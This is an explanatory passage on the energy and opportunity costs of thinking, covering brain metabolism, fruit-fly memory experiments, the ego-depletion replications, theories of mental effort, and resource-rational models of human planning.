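Thinking adds little to the brain's energy use partly because the brain already uses so much at rest. A muscle can use 70 times more oxygen during hard exercise than at rest, but neurons never become that inactive. Grey matter, which contains the brain's cell bodies and most of its synapses, uses about 70% of its energy for signalling. The other 30% goes to general cell maintenance and to maintaining the voltage that keeps neurons ready to fire. In white matter, which carries the long connections between regions, signalling takes only 18%.

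Some of the resting activity seems to protect the cells. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka cite evidence that neurons fire spontaneously to avoid a build-up of toxic forms of oxygen. When mice go hungry, neurons in their visual cortex fire as often as before but save energy by controlling their resting voltage less strictly. Jamadar and colleagues add that a brain with much less background activity would save energy but would be slow to respond when something happened.

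People resting in a scanner are still thinking, and may be planning dinner or worrying about a sore hip. The 5% is therefore the difference in energy use between thinking about the experimenter's problem and thinking about one's own, and it probably underestimates the energy that thought requires. This matters less for the argument from brains than it might seem, because selection can act only on alternatives that an animal actually has, and a person who gives up on a crossword goes on daydreaming, which saves almost no energy.

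The brain can use much less energy, but only when it is not awake. *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* reports that a region's glucose use in deep sleep can fall to half its level during waking rest. Anaesthesia also greatly reduces the brain's energy use, according to *Synapses*. Reptiles may have a way to rest that uses less energy, since they can lie still for long periods and let their bodies cool, which slows their metabolism and their neurons. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka suggest that such animals might save energy by thinking less, but they know of no study that tests this.

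### Where energy limits the brain

Energy constrains how a brain computes. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy that neurons use to combine incoming signals from the energy they use to send signals over long distances. An earlier version of the paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimates that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. Search needs both, so the computation figure alone understates the energy it uses. Someone comparing two routes across a city, for example, has to combine memories, sights and preferences that different brain regions handle. Jamadar and colleagues think that the interactions between such networks may use the most energy when a person goes from resting to working on a task.

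Signals take so much energy that neurons send few of them. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) calculates that the brain would exceed its normal energy use if its neurons fired more than about 3.1 times a second on average. Quanta Magazine gives an average of 4 times a second, so these estimates are rough. A neuron would transmit the most information by firing about 250 times a second, but it transmits the most per unit of ATP by firing fewer than 10 times a second. According to *Information thermodynamics* (2024), the need to save energy probably also explains sparse coding, in which only a small fraction of neurons are active at any moment.

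A brain therefore cannot tackle a hard problem by running all its neurons at full speed. Blood supply may also limit how fast the brain can use energy. The brain takes up to 40% of the oxygen in its blood, compared with 95% for skeletal muscle, and some researchers propose that the density of its smallest blood vessels strictly limits this share. Like a limit on brain size, this limit would not stop a brain from working on a problem for longer.

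### Storing what the brain has learned

Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that energy use is usually highest while people learn a completely new skill, and can fall back to the resting level after training. They suspect that the most demanding tasks are those that require the brain to rewire itself. The best evidence that learning uses a lot of energy comes from fruit flies.

In an experiment described in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, researchers trained flies to associate two stimuli, spacing the sessions so that the flies formed a long-term memory, and then took away their food. The trained flies died about 20% sooner than untrained ones. In another experiment, researchers forced starving flies to form such memories, which shortened their lives by 30%. Well-fed flies can make up for the energy they use. *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body* (Plaçais,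 de Tredern and colleagues, 2017) reports that flies doubled their sugar intake early in long-term memory formation. Energy use also rose in the mushroom body, the fly's main memory centre. This rise was necessary for the memory to form, and producing it artificially was enough to form one.

*Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* describes a second memory pathway in flies that uses almost no energy and does not noticeably shorten a starving fly's life, but whose memories usually fade within four days. The lack of a noticeable effect on lifespan makes it less likely that the stress of training killed the flies in the earlier experiment. When trained with unpleasant stimuli, starved flies stop forming the kind of memory that uses more energy.

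Nobody knows where all this energy goes. *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation* (2023) estimates that the most energy-intensive known process in strengthening a synapse, the chemical modification of its proteins, uses 9 trillionths of a joule over an hour. Even for a thousand synapses, the total is about a thousand times smaller than the flies' behaviour implies. The rest might go to synapses in ways that researchers have not identified, to the wider network or to the fly's body. Teaching flies two associations instead of one would help settle this, because if the energy use doubled, that would suggest the energy goes to the synapses.

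The fly results complicate the idea that saving computation means storing more answers. Using a stored answer may take little energy, but a fly uses a lot of energy to store one permanently, so an answer it needs only once may not be worth storing. Insects may be unusual in this respect, and Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka know of no direct comparison between the energy that insects and mammals use for cognition.

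### Having the machinery and using it

Haueis and Colaço (2025) argue in *Metabolic considerations for cognitive modeling* that energy should play a larger part in theories of how minds work. Considering energy use can rule out theories, since a model that needs more energy than the brain can supply is unrealistic (Bielefeld University, *Thinking Takes Energy*, 2025), and it can also suggest new ones. For example, thick nerve fibres carry signals faster than thin ones but transmit less information per unit of energy (LMU, *considering metabolism in cognitive models*), so a modeller can ask where speed is worth the extra energy.

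Energy use is much less helpful for choosing between theories that both fit within the brain's energy budget. A model in which a commuter compares six routes home and one in which she takes her usual route differ in predicted power use by a watt or two at most, and perhaps by too little for a scanner to detect. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* even questions whether simpler thinking uses less energy. More complex cognition may reuse existing tissue and leave the brain's total energy use unchanged, while some apparently simple tasks, such as learning associations, may take considerable neural resources.

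The evidence suggests that animals spend energy mainly on having a brain, and little extra on using it to think. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka infer that selection has probably acted much more strongly on the structure of brains than on how readily animals use them. They think cognition takes little extra energy because evolution has already made the brain's wiring and signalling so economical. Pressure to save energy shaped computation mainly by changing the brain's design over many generations. It gives an animal that already has such a brain little reason to stop thinking.

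The toy model gives the same result. Once an animal has the machinery to search, it has already spent f, and using x bits of search brings a net gain of x − Lx, which is positive whenever L is below 1. If L counts only energy, it is probably close to zero for an awake mammal, so the animal should search wherever search helps. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka give a similar explanation of curiosity, in which animals explore and play without any reward because their neurons would use most of that energy anyway, so they may as well learn something.

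This weakens the claim that brains plan even though each thought takes a lot of energy. Planning could still have serious disadvantages besides energy use. An animal that stops to think may miss a meal or fail to notice a predator, and Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka's claim that cognition uses little energy doesn't cover these risks.

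## Why mental effort feels costly

An hour of concentration uses about as much extra energy as a fifth of a gram of sugar contains, yet people actively avoid it. Psychologists often study this with the N-back task, in which a participant watches letters appear one at a time and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In the 1-back version she only has to remember the previous letter, while in the 3-back version she has to remember the last three in order and update the list with each new letter.

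*Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) reviews findings from the N-back task, in which people judge whether each item matches the one N steps earlier. As N rises, people rate the task as more effortful, and when they can choose between two levels they usually pick the easier one. They give up money to avoid the hardest levels, and even accept physical pain instead.

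People may avoid hard tasks partly for reasons other than effort. Harder tasks produce more mistakes, and Schulze, Aka and colleagues (2025), in *A Timeline of Cognitive Costs in Decision Making*, warn that a dislike of making errors can look like a dislike of effort. A task can also be difficult without feeling like work, such as making out a blurred picture. Effort ratings depend partly on which other tasks people have in mind. Evidence that people give up money or accept pain to avoid mental effort is harder to dismiss, although a person might also pay to avoid feeling incompetent.

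Brain scans link the avoidance of mental effort to the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps people override automatic responses. *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* reports that the more active this region was during a task, the more people later avoided that task. In a related study, greater activity there predicted weaker brain responses to the payment for the work. A theory of mental effort therefore has to explain why using this region is unpleasant when using the visual system is not.

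### Willpower and sugar

The best-known explanation, ego depletion, is that self-control draws on a limited store. Baumeister and colleagues introduced the theory in 1998. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* compares willpower in the theory to a muscle that tires, so that someone who has just resisted one impulse has less strength to resist the next. Gailliot and colleagues proposed in 2007 that the store was glucose. They reported that self-control lowered blood sugar and that a sugary drink restored performance.

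This is implausible because so little energy is involved. At the rate given above, an eight-minute task uses less than three hundredths of a gram of sugar. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, add that a general shortage of fuel should impair vision as much as self-control. Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, suggest that the relevant store is instead the glycogen in the cells that support neurons. In their model, the brain limits its activity in advance to stay within a longer-term energy budget. The model can explain why people work harder for larger rewards, but it is unclear why a brain would limit its activity to save so little energy.

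The evidence for depletion itself has also weakened. Researchers usually test for it by giving two groups different first tasks, only one of which requires self-control, and then the same second task. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall that their early analysis of published studies found an effect of d = 0.62, meaning the groups' averages differed by 0.62 standard deviations. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen person from the rested group would outperform one from the depleted group about 67% of the time. According to *Cognitive Reserve?*, that analysis covered 198 comparisons, and the effect disappeared when other researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

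Researchers then ran larger tests, registering their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people and found an effect size of d = 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Defenders of the theory replied that the tasks were unlike those in most depletion studies.

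Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues answered that complaint in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) by asking experts on depletion to suggest the tasks. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people. In some laboratories, participants crossed out every letter "e" on a page. On the next page, one group kept the same rule while the other had to check the neighbouring letters for vowels before crossing anything out. Both groups then tried to trace figures, two of which were impossible, and the researchers recorded how long they persisted and how many attempts they made. In the other laboratories, participants spent five minutes writing a story about a trip, and one group could not use the letters "a" or "n". Both groups then answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon contains.

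The overall effect was d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14, so a rested person would beat a depleted one about 52% of the time. The data were 4.4 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of around 0.30. Vohs and colleagues had excluded 30% of participants under rules fixed in advance. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08, statistically significant but still tiny.

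People who wrote without the letters "a" and "n" rated the task as far more effortful than the other writers did (d = 3.09), but they did no worse on the questions that followed (d = 0.01). Their feeling of effort was therefore not a sign that a mental resource had run low.

Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the study does not settle whether depletion exists. A small effect may well exist. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), which used different tasks in 12 laboratories with 1,775 people, found d = 0.10, or 0.16 after excluding participants who might have answered at random. An effect of that size could hardly explain why people pay to avoid a few minutes of mental work.

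### Glutamate after a long day

Mental effort might feel unpleasant because hard thinking leaves behind something the brain has to clear away. Neurons release glutamate to excite other neurons, but too much of it outside the cells can disrupt signalling or damage neurons. Wiehler and colleagues propose that hard mental work lets glutamate build up in the lateral prefrontal cortex, and that the brain responds by making that region harder to activate.

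In one study, 40 people were tested for more than six hours. A group of 24 did a 3-back task and a task whose rules changed often, while the other 16 did a 1-back task and a version of the second task whose rules rarely changed. Between blocks, participants chose between a small reward that took little effort or waiting and €50 that required more, such as a longer wait, 30 minutes on an exercise bike or 30 minutes on another mental task.

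As the day went on, the hard-work group increasingly preferred the easier options, while the easy-work group did not. The shift appeared in choices about waiting and about mental or physical effort, but not in choices about lotteries. By the last session, scans showed that the hard-work group had more glutamate than the easy-work group in the lateral prefrontal cortex, but not in the visual cortex.

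This is suggestive evidence from a small sample. Glutamate differed between the groups mostly because it fell in the easy-work group, whereas Wiehler and colleagues had expected it to rise in the hard-work group. The difference was statistically significant under two of their three ways of scaling the measurement. A measure of how freely glutamate and the related molecule glutamine moved gave a clearer result. It increased only in the hard-work group and was higher in people whose choices shifted more. Wiehler and colleagues say their results are only correlational, and that the brain may be regulating a different substance that rises and falls with glutamate.

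Soutschek and Tobler (2020), in *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, disrupted the lateral prefrontal cortex with brain stimulation. The prospect of effort then reduced the value of rewards more than before, although people also became less tired as they worked. This is causal evidence that the region affects how people weigh effort, but it does not involve glutamate. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* reports that people with moderate glutamate levels in a neighbouring region exerted the most mental effort, and that people with higher levels of lactate and aspartate were more averse to it. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* proposes that the balance of ions around neurons also plays a role in mental fatigue, and notes that brain activity takes several minutes to recover after a memory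 task, and longer after a harder one.

Glutamate build-up is a better candidate explanation for fatigue than for the immediate unpleasantness of effort. Vohs's participants found five minutes of restricted writing very effortful, which leaves little time for the kind of build-up Wiehler and colleagues propose. In Wiehler's experiment, both groups also reported becoming equally tired, although their choices diverged. The groups may have used the rating scale differently because neither knew about the other's tasks, but the result doesn't directly support a link between glutamate and how effort feels.

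### What else the mind could be doing

Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the feeling of effort reflects an opportunity cost. Someone solving an equation cannot use the same mental capacities to plan a holiday or follow a conversation. On this view, the feeling tracks the value of the best activity she is giving up and prompts her to switch when that activity becomes more attractive. The feeling would exist even if thinking used no extra energy.

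The theory predicts that a task should feel harder when a better alternative appears, and that people should keep at it if it pays more. Wiehler and colleagues acknowledge that higher pay tends to improve performance even in exhausted people, which is hard to explain if they have run out of some mental resource. In 2019 Otto and Daw used the rate at which participants had recently been earning rewards to measure what they gave up by spending time on the task. When that rate was high, participants answered faster and made more mistakes, which Otto and Daw interpreted as putting in less effort. The participants could also simply have been hurrying, so the experiment supports the theory but doesn't establish that effort felt worse.

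Otto and colleagues object that the theory may be "under-constrained", using the N-back task as an example. If a person's best alternative is daydreaming, its value is the same whether they are doing the 2-back or the 3-back, so both should feel equally effortful, but the 3-back feels more effortful. A defender can reply that the easier task leaves more capacity free for daydreaming.

Suppose a minute of undisturbed daydreaming is worth 10 units. If any N-back task rules out daydreaming, people lose 10 units a minute at every level. But if the 1-back leaves 60% of their capacity free, the 2-back 30% and the 3-back none, they lose 4, 7 and 10 units. The theory can fit a flat pattern or a rising one, depending on how much capacity each level is assumed to leave free. Researchers could make it more testable by measuring how much people daydream at each level and checking whether this predicts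 their effort ratings.

Wiehler and colleagues raise two more objections to the idea that mental fatigue signals opportunity cost. If a more rewarding activity is available, the brain could switch to it without producing a feeling of fatigue, and people with burnout or depression feel an exhaustion that keeps them from enjoying other activities. Schulze and colleagues partly answer the first objection by arguing that an unpleasant feeling can motivate people to use scarce mental resources carefully. The second is weaker than it appears, because a signal that usually tracks opportunity cost could malfunction, as pain sometimes persists after an injury has healed.

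### Why tasks get in each other's way

Mental effort has an opportunity cost only if using the mind for one thing prevents its use for another. Brains have billions of neurons, so it is not obvious why they can't solve an equation and plan a holiday at once. Otto and colleagues review Musslick and Cohen's (2021) argument that the limit comes from sharing representations, the patterns of brain activity that stand for things and tasks.

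Sharing representations between tasks makes learning faster. Someone who speaks Spanish can learn Italian quickly because much of what she knows applies to both. But if she tries to write an Italian letter while holding a Spanish conversation, words from one language keep intruding on the other. Even a little overlap can cause severe interference, so a brain with shared representations has to prioritize one task at a time. Separate representations for every task would avoid the interference, but the brain would then have to learn more from scratch. People can learn to combine some tasks, but only with extreme amounts of practice and mostly when the tasks use different senses and responses.

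The explanation has some experimental support. In one study that Otto and colleagues describe, people preferred updating the contents of their memory frequently to holding the same contents for longer, which fits the idea that a held item blocks other uses of memory. In another, researchers asked people what wages they wanted for slightly different versions of the N-back memory task. People wanted some of the highest wages for ignoring distracting letters.

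Shared representations help explain where opportunity cost comes from more than they compete with it as an explanation. They also explain why vision seems effortless, since much of early visual processing runs automatically and doesn't compete for the same machinery. Otto and colleagues suggest that the 2-back feels worse than the 1-back because it requires more memory operations per letter and so blocks more of the machinery. They present this as speculation, and here too, nobody can test it without first measuring the amount of blocking.

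### The cost of updating beliefs

Zénon and colleagues (2019) locate the cost in changing one's mind. Before a person sees a stimulus or chooses an action, she has some expectation about the result, which statisticians call a prior. Afterwards she has an updated belief, the posterior. The effort is proportional to the distance between them, which information theorists measure with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

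D = Σ q(i) log₂ [q(i) / p(i)]

Here p(i) and q(i) are the prior and posterior probabilities of possibility i, and the sum runs over all the possibilities. The result is in bits. Picking one of two equally likely responses takes 1 bit, and picking one of eight takes 3. If a commuter takes her usual route 90% of the time and a detour 10% of the time, choosing the usual route takes about 0.15 bits and choosing the detour takes about 3.3. The theory therefore gives a reason why habits feel easy and departing from them feels like work.

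The N-back is harder to fit because a participant only ever answers "match" or "no match", so if the two are equally likely, the answer takes 1 bit at every level. The extra cost of higher levels must come from updating memories that do not affect the current answer. Otto and colleagues illustrate this by training small recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next, on either the 1-back or the 2-back. The 2-back network has to store the letter it has just seen for use on the next step, and its internal state changed more than the 1-back network's when a letter appeared. But the 2-back network also showed more interference, as the theory of shared representations predicts, so the simulations don't distinguish between the two theories.

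The theory has two further problems. If people dislike updating, it is odd that they preferred frequent updating to holding information steady. The theory also assumes that larger updates use more energy, but evidence on brain metabolism suggests that the extra energy is small. Otto and colleagues discuss a related theory, network control, that has the same difficulty. It proposes that effortful thought requires patterns of brain activity that the brain's wiring makes hard to reach, so the brain needs stronger input to reach and hold them. The "energy" in such models is a calculated quantity, and a large value need not mean that the brain burns much more fuel.

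### When people choose effort

People also seek out mental effort, for example by solving Sudoku puzzles on the train or buying crossword books. Schulze and colleagues point out that opportunity cost can explain this, because leaving mental capacity idle also wastes it. On a long train journey with nothing else to do, a puzzle displaces almost nothing, and boredom prompts the traveller to find a use for her mind. In a busy office, the same puzzle would displace work or conversation.

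Experience can also change how people value effort. Clay and colleagues reported in 2022 that rewarding people for mental effort made them value mental work more for its own sake. Yee (2024), in *Neural and Computational Mechanisms of Motivation and Decision-making*, notes that effort can add to or subtract from the value of an activity, and concludes that the mechanism behind effort's cost "remains elusive". Otto and colleagues add the example of flow, the absorbed state of someone whose skill matches the challenge. Flow can require sustained concentration yet feel almost effortless.

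These cases make it unlikely that the unpleasantness of effort directly reflects how hard the brain is working. They don't rule out a physical cost, since people climb mountains for pleasure even though their muscles burn energy.

### The likeliest source of the cost

Opportunity cost is the best-supported explanation of why mental effort feels unpleasant from the start, provided that the explanation also specifies which tasks compete for the same mental machinery. It explains why pay can restore tired people's performance, why idleness is unpleasant, and why seeing is not tiring in the way that arithmetic is, all without assuming that thinking uses much energy. Confidence should be moderate, because researchers have rarely measured the value of the alternatives and the machinery each task occupies independently of the effort they are trying to explain. After hours of hard work, glutamate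 or another by-product may separately add to the unpleasantness.

If this is right, the second premise of the argument from brains, that pressure to save computation falls on thinking itself, holds only where one use of a mind competes with another. L in the toy model is then an opportunity cost that changes from moment to moment. A woman waiting at a bus stop with nothing else to think about gives up almost nothing by planning her week, but planning it while crossing a busy road could get her killed. Selection would then favour animals that think at the right times, but not necessarily animals that think less overall.

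A mind with spare machinery and no better use for it would not face this pressure, except from any need to clear by-products. For an AI system, the equivalent question is whether the computation used for search could improve performance more elsewhere. Vendrov argues that in a network of fixed size it usually could.

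## Resource rationality, or when thinking is worth its cost

If the main drawback of thinking is that it keeps the mind from doing other things, the mind should keep thinking only while it expects to gain more from thinking than from those other things. The theory of resource rationality makes this idea precise enough to calculate with.

### From "good enough" to a formula

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued that a good decision strategy must suit both the environment and the limits of the mind that uses it. He suggested that people often "satisfice", meaning they take the first option that is good enough. For example, someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5 may take the second without looking at the other five, because all its possible payoffs are above $5.

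Computer scientists later applied the idea to machines. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated a computation as an action, which takes time and has an expected benefit like any other. Russell and others defined a "bounded-optimal" program as one that performs at least as well as any other program the same computer could run. A computer can always meet this standard, whereas perfect rationality often requires more computation than any machine can do.

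Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned this into a method for studying people. The researcher describes a problem that people face, lists the mental operations they could use on it and what each one costs, and works out the best strategy. She then compares that strategy with what people do and revises her assumptions if the two differ. For a single decision, the best strategy is

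h* = argmax over h in H { E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h] }

Here h is a strategy, H is the set of strategies this particular brain can run, u is how good a result is for the person, and E is an expected value, or average over what might happen. The cost depends on how long the strategy takes, how much mental capacity it occupies, and λ, which Lieder and Griffiths define as the opportunity cost of that capacity per unit of time. This makes λ similar to L in the toy model.

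Suppose a shopper needs a kettle and has three strategies. Picking the first one on the shelf takes 1 minute and gets her a kettle worth 6 on average. Comparing three takes 5 minutes and raises the average to 8, and comparing all twenty takes 40 minutes and raises it to 9. The table shows what is left after subtracting the value of her time.

| Strategy | Price 0.01 a minute | Price 0.1 a minute | Price 1 a minute |
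|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first | 5.99 | 5.9 | 5 |
| Compare three | 7.95 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Compare all twenty | 8.6 | 5 | −31 |

A shopper sheltering from the rain should compare all twenty kettles in a shop, while one with a train to catch should take the first one. Both are resource-rational, although only the shopper who compares them all buys the best kettle.

Unbounded optimality, the standard in classical expected utility theory, would have both shoppers compare every kettle, because it ignores the time and effort that comparing takes. Ecological rationality, which Gerd Gigerenzer and others developed from Simon's work, is closer to resource rationality. Its supporters also think people use simple heuristics and that a heuristic works well only in the right environment. But they usually begin with a heuristic, such as judging by the single most informative clue, and ask where it succeeds.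 They reject the idea of an optimal strategy, whereas resource-rational analysts try to calculate one.

This calculation can produce heuristics that nobody had thought of. Lieder and Griffiths describe a program that searched for the best way to choose between several gambles when the stakes were low and one outcome was far more likely than the rest. The best strategy it found was to look only at what each gamble pays under the most likely outcome and take the first that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people did use this rule on such problems.

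### The value of one more thought

The same reasoning applies to each step of thought within a decision. The value of a computation is

expected value of the best option after thinking − value of the best option now − cost of the thought

Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is equally likely to be worth 6 or 14, so B is also worth 10 on average. If a person examines B before choosing, half the time she finds it is worth 14 and takes it, and half the time she finds it is worth 6 and takes A. Her expected payoff rises from 10 to 12, so examining B is worthwhile if the time and effort it takes are worth less than 2 to her.

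If A is worth 13, examining B still leads her to switch half the time, but switching gains her only 1, so her expected payoff rises by 0.5, from 13 to 13.5. Thinking has value in this sense only if it might lead to a different action. If A is worth 15, nothing she could learn about B would change her choice, so examining it gains her nothing.

Uncertainty makes thinking more valuable. If A is worth 10 and B is equally likely to be worth 2 or 18, the gain from examining B doubles from 2 to 4, even though B's average is the same. Repetition also makes thinking more valuable. With the original gain of 2 per choice, if the person will face the same choice twenty times and B's value stays fixed, examining B once is worth up to 40, provided she can remember the answer and so doesn't need to search again.

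### Sequences of thoughts

Judging each thought separately can go wrong, because a thought that is useless alone may be valuable as the first of several. Suppose A is still worth 10, but B is now a journey with two legs, each equally likely to be worth 7 or −1, so B is worth 6 on average. Learning about the first leg would change B's expected value to either 10 or 2. It brings no immediate gain, because B would at best equal A.

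But if the first leg is good, the traveller faces the earlier problem again, because B will be worth 6 or 14 depending on the second leg. Examining the second leg then has an expected gain of 2. The first leg is good half the time, so the plan has an expected gain of 1. She always examines the first leg but examines the second only half the time, so if each examination has a cost of c, the plan's expected cost is 1.5c. The plan is worthwhile if c is less than two-thirds. A "myopic" thinker, who values each thought as if it were her last, would never examine the first leg.

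Under the best plan, she also abandons B if the first leg is bad, because even a good second leg would leave it worth only 6. Psychologists call this pruning, because the thinker cuts off a branch of the tree of possible futures without exploring it further.

Choosing what to think about is itself a sequential decision problem, called a meta-level decision problem. Its states are the thinker's possible beliefs, and its actions are the thoughts she could have next, plus the option of stopping. Each thought carries a penalty, and when she stops she receives the expected value of the best plan she has found. Researchers can solve small versions of this problem with the same mathematics they use to find the best moves in a game.

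### Planning at three seconds a thought

In 2022 a team of psychologists tested whether people plan in this way. Because thoughts can't be observed directly, the team used mouse clicks to stand in for them. In the first experiment, 95 people guided a cartoon spider through three moves on a web. Each place on the web held a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely. Clicking on a place revealed its value, but the participant had to wait three seconds before clicking again. Participants could reveal only places next to the start or next to one they had already revealed, and they could stop clicking and move the spider at any time.

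The theory gives an upper limit on what a click can be worth here. Before any clicks, every route is worth zero on average. The first click reveals −10, −5, 5 or 10, and the participant can avoid a bad result by taking another route, so she gains (0 + 0 + 5 + 10)/4 = 3.75 points on average. If a click costs more than that, the best strategy is not to plan at all. If it costs less, the best strategy is usually to keep exploring whichever route looks best so far, and to stop when one route is far enough ahead of the others.

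People did something close to this. They continued, 81.5% of the time, with a route that looked best, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. They earned 4.94 points more per round than random clicking, and 0.92 fewer than the best possible strategy with the same number of clicks. They were also more likely to stop when one route was well ahead, but they gave the lead less weight than the best strategy does.

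The team then compared the optimal model with 48 combinations of simpler heuristics. Each combination used one of three orders of search:

- Breadth-first search looks at every first move before any second move.
- Depth-first search follows one route to its end before trying another.
- Best-first search continues with whichever route looks most promising.

Each order could also include any of four shortcuts, such as pruning bad routes or never looking beyond a set number of moves. The team fitted the models to part of each person's data and tested them on the rest, which makes it harder for a model to succeed merely by having more adjustable parts. The optimal model predicted best over the whole group, but the individual results were close. It was the best fit for 45 people, compared with 41 for a best-first heuristic and nine for another model.

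The optimal model's advantage became clearer in the second experiment, where 298 people each planned in one of three environments. When the large gains and losses came at the first step of each route, the best strategy was close to breadth-first search. When they came at the last step, it was close to depth-first search, and when they could be anywhere, it was close to best-first search. People changed their order of clicking to match, so a single fixed heuristic could explain one group but not all three.

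In the third experiment, 291 people could click on places in any order. When the largest gains and losses were at the end, they tended to look there first and work backwards. But when every step mattered equally, they still preferred to start at the beginning, although starting with the second step would have been just as good. In the last experiment, 93 people planned a road trip and typed in the names of cities to see hotel prices. The optimal model predicted their choices best only after the team added a preference for thinking forwards. Without that preference, breadth-first search predicted them better.

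The four experiments covered eight environments, and the optimal model beat every combination of the original heuristics in seven of them. When the team gave the heuristics better stopping rules, the optimal model still beat them in six. This is good evidence that people adapt their search to the problem, though not that they search optimally. Lieder and Griffiths report from earlier related work that people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, but agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time.

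The experiments may overstate how well people plan. The screen kept every revealed number in view, so participants did not have to remember them. The webs were small and predictable, and people practised with immediate feedback. But the experiments are unusually relevant to speed pressure, because every step of search carried an unavoidable penalty and most participants kept searching anyway.

### Breaking a problem into parts

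People can also reduce the computation that search requires by setting subgoals. Someone who wants to post a letter after work may not know the way from her office to the post office, but may know a café that lies roughly between them. Planning a route to the café and then another to the post office may be easier than planning the whole trip at once, even if the walk is slightly longer.

Splitting a plan into parts can greatly reduce the number of sequences to consider. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues note in their 2026 review, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, that N decisions with K options each produce K^N possible sequences. Ten decisions with three options each produce 59,049. A planner who knows a good halfway point has two problems of five decisions, each with 243 sequences, for a total of 486.

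In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues calculated which subgoals are worth having. They scored each plan by adding the number of steps in the route to the time a search algorithm took to find it, so lower scores were better. They then looked for the subgoals that gave the best average score over all the trips a person might make. The best subgoals depend on how the planner searches. A subgoal helped methodical algorithms but hindered one that wandered at random, because a random walker could reach the goal without passing through the subgoal.

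Correa and colleagues compared their theory with others on all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight places. They then tested 806 people on 30 of these networks. Each person first practised travelling between places on one network. The researchers put the places at random positions on the screen so people could not simply head in the right direction. They also added short trips to places each person had visited less often, because people might otherwise have named the places they had seen most. Finally, they asked people which places they would visit on the way or use as subgoals, and which one they would choose for instant teleportation.

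The amount of computation needed for planning explained people's choices of subgoals better than two rival theories of what subgoals are for. A simpler rule, choosing the place that lies on the largest number of shortest routes, fitted even better. This rule closely matches the best choices under the theory for one common search algorithm, so it may approximate the full calculation with less computation. The experiment shows that people choose subgoals that would save computation, but it cannot show that they use subgoals for that reason.

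### Where the theory predicts search

Resource rationality predicts that people will search selectively, thinking ahead when the best action is uncertain, the stakes are high and no stored answer will do, and acting without much thought otherwise. Kuperwajs and colleagues review several findings that fit this pattern. People stop exploring unpromising branches, and in one fast-moving game they looked fewer steps ahead rather than calculate each step less precisely. Chess players spend longer on positions where deeper thought would improve their move more.

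One model in the review, plan-until-habit, combines search with caching. The planner looks a few steps ahead, then uses habit to estimate the value of everything beyond that point. Searching one step further is worthwhile only if the result might change the planner's choice. The model can explain why people plan less far ahead under time pressure and why they shift from planning to habit as they practise.

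Even strong pressure to think less may leave a little search in place. Lieder and Griffiths describe a calculation by Edward Vul and colleagues of how many times a person should imagine the outcome of an action before choosing. The best number is one when acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining, and it rises with the stakes.

Limited computation may even be a reason to have goals. Lieder and Griffiths point out that a mind with unlimited computing power would not need them, because it could score every possible outcome of every action. A person cannot do this but can pick a goal and work backwards from it, ignoring almost everything irrelevant to it. Lieder and Griffiths offer this as an explanation to develop and have not derived it mathematically. If it is right, pressure to compute less can make a mind more goal-directed, the opposite of what people who hope for heuristics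 assume.

The theory can predict only which of its available strategies a mind will use. The set H in the formula includes search if the brain can already search, but the formula does not explain how the brain acquired that ability. In the toy model's terms, resource rationality is about L and assumes f has already been incurred. It supports the fourth premise of the argument from brains, that search persists because it is worth using where cached answers fail, but only for minds that can already search.

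### Fitting the costs to the behaviour

Critics worry that a researcher can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing the right costs. Suppose a person ignores option B in the first example. Her cost of thinking may be above 2, she may underestimate how uncertain B's value is, or she may have made a mistake. Her choice alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and a researcher who is free to set the cost can always pick the first.

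In a commentary published with the 2020 article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that the approach does not restrict which limits a model can assume. A model of memory may assume that storage is scarce, a model of reasoning that people can consider only a few variables, and a model of decisions that time is scarce. The resulting theories have little in common. The three prefer to assume the same constraint in every model, a limit on how many bits of information the mind can carry from one point to another.

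Lieder and Griffiths accept that careless assumptions about the resources that thinking uses can produce bad models. They recommend measuring mental limits independently, for example by testing someone's memory before predicting her decisions. Where this is impossible, they recommend judging a model by how well it predicts behaviour not used to build it. In another commentary, Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin suggest studying children, whose mental limits change measurably with age. On a simple task, children of six and seven combined what they had learned with what they saw as well as adults did. This suggests that their failures on harder versions come from limited resources rather than a faulty method.

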